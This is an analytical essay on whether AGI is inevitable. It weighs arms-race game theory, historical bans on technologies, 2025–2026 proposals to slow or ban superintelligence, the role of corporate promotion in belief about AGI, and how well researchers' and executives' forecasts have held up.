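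Amodei argued for the third premise in January. In his view, if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement.

The desire for AI is strong. Amodei estimates that trillions of dollars a year are at stake, and President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Commercial demand probably pushes towards AGI, because developers have so far found it worthwhile to train one general model for many jobs. Customers might still be satisfied with less, since a company that wants cheaper software does not need a system that can also judge philosophical arguments. Governments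 can change commercial demand. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulations affect which uses of a technology make money.

Whether rivals can hold back depends on what they expect to gain by winning. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, compares several simple games between two players. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player should then build whatever the other does. Now suppose the players are building AI, and that if either of them builds it, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both of them ten units. One player's expected payoffs are:

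| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by doing what the other does. If each is confident that the other won't build AGI, neither has a reason to build it, even without a binding treaty.

With Grace's other numbers unchanged, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never if it is above 90%. She cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%, which would mean an ordinary arms race. But Grace says her numbers are made up, and the destruction of humanity is surely much worse than losing a race. If it is ten times as bad as losing, the 45% threshold falls to about 8%, in the middle of the researchers' range. So it is far from obvious that each AI developer has to race.

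Some of them can also hinder others. In January, Amodei himself proposed slowing authoritarian states by a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking machines. This would probably become less effective over time. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient every year, then in five years a developer could repeat Astra's training run with about 400 of the same chips, which would be much harder for inspectors to find than 100,000.

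Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more general version of the premise that research will not end. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A nuclear war that permanently ended research would not refute the conjecture, because the conjecture applies only if research continues. A thousand-year ban on AGI would not refute it either, because it sets no date. The conjecture therefore supports, at most, the claim that AGI will come eventually if research continues. Bostrom has recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, rather than letting technology take its course.

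### Expecting an invention that nobody can specify

Van Rooij and colleagues would reject the argument's first premise because they demand a tractable procedure from anyone who calls AGI inevitable, and nobody has one. Hattiangadi and colleagues similarly object that nobody has a roadmap.

People have correctly predicted inventions before they knew how to build them. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous energy if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He applied for a patent without knowing of any such element. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938, and Szilard helped to build the first working reactor, in Chicago, in 1942. In 1809 the English engineer George Cayley was confident that people would soon travel by air, although no engine was yet light enough. Powered flight took much longer than he expected,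 and the Wright brothers did not take off until 1903.

Other expectations of this kind failed. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold with furnaces and acids. They lacked both an example, such as the birds Cayley could watch, and a sound theory, such as the physics Szilard could use. People who expect AGI have the brain as an example and a long record of progress, so their position is closer to Cayley's. That is a good reason to think AGI is likely, but Cayley's case is also a reason to be cautious about predicting when it will arrive.

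Van Rooij and colleagues therefore demand too much of anyone who says only that AGI will probably come. Their demand is more reasonable for people who say that the search is bound to succeed, because an analogy with birds is not enough to support that claim. But even a working procedure would not make AGI inevitable, since people could decide not to use it.

### Technologies that people held back

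Grace points out that the world often holds back valuable technologies because of concerns about safety or ethics. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Technologies can also arrive slowly when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

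Human reproductive cloning is an especially clear case, because as far as anyone knows, nobody has done it. It is probably feasible, since scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by 2018. Dozens of countries forbid it, but they give up very little, since a cloned baby gives a country no advantage for decades, if ever, and many cloned animals die before or soon after birth. Genetic enhancement is a somewhat better comparison to AGI. Grace notes that countries barely pursue it, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no agreement to avoid it. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. Still, any benefit would take a generation, while an AI company can sell a new model the day it finishes testing.

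Supersonic airliners show that people can abandon a technology they already have. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and no airliner has flown as fast since. The main reasons were fuel costs and noise, so this was mostly a case of weak demand. Concorde also doesn't count against the completion conjecture, because engineers did build it, and AGI's inevitability only requires that somebody build it once.

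The incentives to develop weapons were the most comparable to those for AGI. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties, inspections and promises of protection are probably much of the reason, but they limited the spread of a weapon that already existed. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Governments did ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, but they had limited military value.

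A ban on AGI would be harder to keep than any of these bans, because AI brings quick profits as well as military power, and developers could approach AGI through a series of useful products with no obvious place to stop. The historical record can understate how common restraint is, because people rarely notice technologies that engineers dropped at the planning stage. It can also overstate it, because a technology that nobody has built yet may still arrive. The cases are good evidence that people can delay a valuable technology by decades, but much weaker evidence that they can permanently prevent one that powerful rivals all want.

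### Attempts to slow or ban development

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Prince Harry. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported that in a poll of 2,000 US adults, which the institute published the same week, 64% wanted superhuman AI banned or suspended until it was proven safe. Although SiliconANGLE's headline refers to AGI, the proposed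 ban would not cover AI that only matches people.

The companies' own staff made a more cautious request in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI, without asking anyone to slow down yet. Experts told her that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would fall behind less careful rivals. The companies want a neutral party to check that everyone slows down together. That fits Grace's game, in which players who would both prefer to hold back need a reason to trust each other.

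Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had made safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The ban would also cover AGI, because the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A court might decide that Astra already meets this definition.

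The bill has not become law. It had no number when the sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, and Cappelletti gives it little chance in a Congress that Republicans control. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Opponents of such limits argue that China would carry on while the United States stopped. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union, and the bill would require the government to seek international agreements. Reagan's treaty is an encouraging precedent for cooperation between rivals, but inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can judge what a computer program can do.

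The Trump administration chose voluntary measures instead. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight while development continues. In November Amodei proposed laws that would include a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. By December none of these efforts had produced a binding limit on how capable AI may become.

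This makes it more likely that somebody will build AGI, if it is feasible. But the obstacles to a ban, votes in Congress and distrust between rivals, can change. Before the Hugging Face break-in, few people would have expected the head of a leading AI company to call for a slowdown.

### Whether the belief makes itself true

Believing that AGI is inevitable can help bring it about. In Grace's game with a 50% chance of disaster, a player should build as soon as she thinks the other is more than 20% likely to. Two players who would both rather hold back may therefore build because each has heard that the other is bound to. An engineer with doubts about AI will also find it easier to work on if she expects others to build AGI anyway, because she will think her own work makes little difference. Politicians who share the belief have less reason to attempt a treaty.

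Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. Fear that Germany would build one first helped to start the project and led many of the scientists to join. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason, but almost everyone else stayed and the work continued.

Believing that AGI is coming can lead people to buy chips and recruit engineers, but it cannot make an infeasible machine work. It can also lead people to oppose development. Those who expect dangerous AI to arrive soon unless somebody acts have organised most of the calls to slow down. If AGI arrives mainly because companies and governments were convinced that their rivals would build it, it will not have been inevitable in the strongest sense, since they could have avoided it by trusting each other.

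## How much of the belief comes from promotion

Most politicians can't judge for themselves how close AI is to matching people, so they rely on others, including the companies that sell it. On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that the European Union's next budget should be more flexible, because the current one commits 90% of the money in advance. She used AI as an example of how quickly plans go out of date. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she said that at the time of the last budget negotiations "we" had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

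The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission what this claim was based on. Combs reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually disclosed it had relied on statements by Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman. Amodei and Altman run companies that sell AI, and Huang's company sells AI chips.

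On 10 November the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) places the signatories in Europe, the UK and North America, and CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims* lists cognitive science, psychology and computer science among their fields. A forum user called Lapra copied names from the letter, including Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, who helped write the claimed proof that nobody can learn a human-like mind from data. A week later Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, counted more than 200 signatories, including themselves.

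The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) quotes the letter's opening. The scientists called von der Leyen's statement "unscientific and inaccurate", and described the executives' claims as marketing that rested on profit and ideology "rather than empirical evidence and formal proof". Asking for formal proof is odd, since no forecast about technology has one. Their practical requests were more reasonable. Besides a retraction, they wanted the Commission to check companies' claims about their products and to seek impartial scientific evidence.

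A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested (RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). This is partly fair, because von der Leyen had said "approach", which some reports of the letter changed to "reach". But "we expect this to happen already next year" is still a prediction, and the spokesperson offered no better evidence for it.

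The prediction was roughly right. In 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people who finished them. It remained poor at deciding which research was worth doing, but the word "approach" is vague enough to allow for that. So the scientists had good grounds for criticizing the Commission's sources but only a weak case that the statement was inaccurate. Officials could have cited better evidence at the time, such as the trend METR had published in March 2025 for the length of tasks AI could complete. That would have justified saying that progress was fast, but not naming a year.

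Von der Leyen cited company leaders again in September 2026, this time in favour of slowing down. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her as saying, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier" almost wholesale. A warning that could cost the speaker money is usually more credible than a boast, but the leading companies would keep their lead if everyone slowed down together, so they have less to lose from such a rule than it might appear.

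### What promises do

Since the 1990s, sociologists have studied how promises about a technology help bring it about. Harro van Lente described how a promise can become a requirement. When chip engineers say they can double the number of transistors on a chip in two years, equipment makers and software companies plan for it, and the engineers then have to deliver or disappoint them. Chips improved in roughly this way for decades. A promise can therefore be self-serving and influential and still come true.

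In his 1990 study of missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie found that the people most certain of the missiles' accuracy were those who were committed to the programme but worked at some distance from the laboratory. The engineers who built the missiles and the outsiders who opposed them were less certain. A politician who quotes an AI executive is in a similar position to MacKenzie's most certain group. The pattern only partly fits AI, because many AI engineers are also very confident.

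Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that hype about AGI can last much longer than ordinary hype, which is short-lived because a product appears and buyers find out whether it works. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise now, and investment and attention can continue. He lists the uncertainties that sustain it, including what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and what it would be worth. Because the promise is vague, a company that fails to produce AGI can change the definition or the date, whereas one that promised insulin and failed to produce it would find it hard to recover.

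Belsunces Gonçalves bases his argument on statements and documents from the leaders of the AGI business, and calls his paper theoretical. It is good evidence of how they talk and a plausible account of why that might work, but it does not measure whether anybody came to believe in AGI as a result. He also counts fears about human survival among the uncertainties that sustain the hype, which makes the theory difficult to test because optimistic and frightening forecasts would both support it. Executives have also made many dated short-term forecasts, which other people have been able to score for accuracy.

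*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), by a sociologist and a linguist, makes a more political argument. Hanna and Bender say that AGI has no precise meaning and that people define it to suit their own finances. They argue that the promise of AGI attracts private and public money and gives politicians an excuse to leave AI companies alone. In January 2025 the investor Masayoshi Son stood beside President Trump at the launch of Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, and said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Hanna and Bender also think such promises helped a ten-year ban on state AI laws pass the House of Representatives. A month after they wrote, the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

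They are right that the word is hard to define. Their argument is weaker when they describe a chatbot as a program proficient only at predicting words and treat the idea that it could do science as part of the myth. That view was already doubtful in 2025, and AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics.

Shrishak and Birhane look for the effects in European policy. The Commission's AI Continent plan says that the next generation of models should bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also point to the Commission's own AI tool, which will cost about €7 million over three years, and to the EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The quotation shows that AGI now appears in official documents. The spending is weaker evidence, because the EU could want help with drafting, or more computing power for its companies,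 without believing in AGI.

### Who gains from the belief

The definition of AGI has had direct financial consequences for OpenAI. Its agreement with Microsoft, its biggest early backer, gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reached AGI. Hanna and Bender mention a leaked version that defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any announcement of AGI by OpenAI.

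Under the original terms, OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by denying it for as long as possible. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His remark deserves as much suspicion as Altman's optimism, because it also suited his company.

Investors are a larger source of money. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that doubts about AGI did not stop OpenAI from raising the largest single funding round of any private technology start-up. It raised $40 billion in March 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion. But buying shares at that price did not require anyone to think that AGI was likely. If success would make the company worth $10 trillion and failure would make it worthless, a 3% chance of success is enough to justify $300 billion:

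0.03 × $10 trillion = $300 billion.

An investor could think AGI was 97% likely to fail and still break even on average if the payoff were large enough. The amount people invest is therefore a better guide to how valuable they think AGI might be than to how likely they think it is.

More of the money now comes from customers. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). A company can pay for a program to write its software without believing in AGI, as long as the program works.

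Companies clearly gain if people believe in AGI, but there is much less evidence on whether their promotion produced the belief. One could test this by showing executives' forecasts to half of a random sample of people and comparing their expectations with those of the other half. The timing of changes in belief can't settle the question alone. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. In its 2023 survey, that date moved to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it both advertised the technology effectively and showed what it could actually do.

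The von der Leyen case is better evidence than most because the Commission named its sources, but officials who list their sources after a speech may include some they found only when somebody asked. Todd reports that the general public, who see plenty of advertising and little research, underestimated recent progress by more than AI experts did. If promotion were the main influence on people's expectations, one would expect the public to have overestimated it.

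### Believers before the industry, and outside it

The belief is much older than the AI companies. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, wrote to a newspaper that machines would one day rule the world and that no philosophical person could doubt it. He was probably half joking, but few statements of the inevitability claim are clearer. Alan Turing said in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would probably soon surpass human abilities. In 1965 his wartime colleague I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than itself. Good, who like Butler and Turing had no AI product to sell, thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

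Other early believers did have something to gain. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop was an application for money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Hanna and Bender quote Marvin Minsky's 1956 remark that people are "certain kinds of very complicated machines" as an early attempt to inspire awe. It may have been, but the remark is also a premise of the argument from physics, and a wish to impress people would not make it false.

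So people can come to believe in AGI without an industry to persuade them, but this doesn't show how much the industry has added. Few researchers talked seriously about human-level machines for much of the 1970s and 1980s, and far more people believe in AGI now. Both AI's results and its marketing have improved greatly since then.

Some believers gave up money or a job to warn people. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Kokotajlo had been expecting rapid progress since before he worked there.

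Critics sometimes answer that warnings are advertisements too, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Altman and Amodei all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. The critics' explanation could be right about a chief executive, but it fits Hinton poorly, because he no longer had a product to advertise, and it also fits Kokotajlo poorly. People who warn about AI gain attention and donations if others believe them, so they are promoters in a broad sense, but it would be strange to attribute their belief to marketing.

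The philosopher Dan Williams, a sceptic, rejects promotion as an explanation. He is discussing a stronger view than belief in AGI, namely that within a few years AI will automate its own development, become far more capable than people and rapidly transform the world. He argues that this view can't be dismissed as the ramblings of charlatans like Elizabeth Holmes, whose company Theranos sold blood tests that did not work, because AI verifiably works in countless fields and many well-informed people outside the AI companies also hold the view.

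Williams defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is progressing rapidly, does not call it fancy autocomplete, and does not assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could have. She doubts the predicted speed and scale of the change. One reason is that extraordinary events are rare, so people should have very strong evidence before expecting the greatest transformation in history within a few years. Williams thinks none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that the believers are at least right about the direction of change.

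This position is sensible, though being right about the direction is a modest achievement. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2128 agree on the direction but would give a government very different advice. Williams' point is more useful against people who think the whole idea is a sales pitch. If they are wrong about the direction, refuting a particular executive's date will not remove the problem.

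Sceptics have interests of their own. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, like earlier technologies. They say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their essay setting out this view became the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and are turning it into a book. Hanna and Bender recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, at the end of their article. The money involved is tiny beside Nvidia's, but sceptics also benefit from a reputation for seeing through hype, which admitting a mistake could damage. Since both sides have interests, it helps to ask what researchers with no newsletter to promote believe, and whose predictions have come true.

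### What researchers tell surveys

The most quoted figure on the sceptics' side comes from *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025), published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In its survey of 475 researchers, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, according to TechSpot. About two thirds of the respondents worked in universities and just over half in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

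This is good evidence that belief in scaling was not the consensus among academic researchers in early 2025, whatever company leaders were saying. The result covers only current approaches, though people often quote it as if it were about AGI in general. A researcher who expects AGI in 2040 from a method nobody has invented yet would also have answered "very unlikely". Respondents also had to decide what counted as a current approach. Someone who thought of it as a bigger network trained on more text could reasonably be much more doubtful than someone who included reinforcement learning and teams of agents. How well 475 people represent the field also depends on who received the survey and who ignored it.

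AI Impacts asks about dates instead. In 2023 it surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them, about 15% of those contacted, answered. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the answers should have been similar. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap suggests that most respondents had no settled view. Their answers are poor evidence of when AGI will arrive, but they do show that few AI researchers thought it impossible.

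The same kind of researchers did better with concrete questions. In the first of these surveys, in 2016, they predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back after ChatGPT appeared and concluded that on the whole they had got the pace "just right". They did far worse on mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium problems until about 2054, but AI solved one in less than two years.

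The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a newer project that surveys the same panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. Its wording has also caused problems. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects that respondents had to choose among these three, with no option for anyone who expected something else. Other critics noticed that panelists had actually predicted how the panel itself would vote in 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, which is different from thinking there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. The institute revised its report.

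### Whose forecasts came true

The early believers were much too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Both took about forty years, if one counts a computer program's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer would be able to convince three in ten interrogators that it was a person after five minutes of conversation. GPT-4 did that in an experiment in 2024. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century either.

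More recently, most forecasters have made the opposite mistake. In October 2026 Todd compared the previous 18 months of progress with what people had predicted. Some of his results are:

| Measure | Who made the forecast | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
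| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most others on both of the tests in the table, but still too low. He reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

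This is strong evidence against the idea that company leaders' forecasts are just marketing. The leaders partly control what happens next, so they probably know something about it. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was not true by the autumn outside a few AI companies, but the forecast looks much less absurd now than when he made it.

There are reasons to be careful with Todd's verdict. He writes a newsletter about AGI and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has an interest in the result, although he is frank about his own misses. Eighteen months is also a short period, and one that favoured optimists. In 2016 Elon Musk, who now also runs an AI company, promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and it did not. The underestimates were also not universal.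 Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that another group's median predictions for 2025 were mostly close. The group expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Its only large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where its prediction was 20 percentage points too low.

A few people made good predictions over longer periods. In 2021, Kokotajlo published a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well. *2025 in AI predictions* records the journalist Kevin Roose's 2025 prediction that one or more companies would *claim* to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Brockman and Huang made that claim in September 2026.

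Nearly all of these forecasts concern test scores, revenue and announcements a year or two ahead. A good record on them is a reason to take a person's next short-term forecast seriously, but only a weak reason to trust their view of when machines will match people at everything. Simon was right that computers would win at chess and prove new theorems, but this took four times as long as he predicted. An executive who made the same mistake today would predict two years for something that took eight. That error would matter a great deal to anyone drawing up a seven-year budget, but it would have hardly any bearing on whether AGI is possible.
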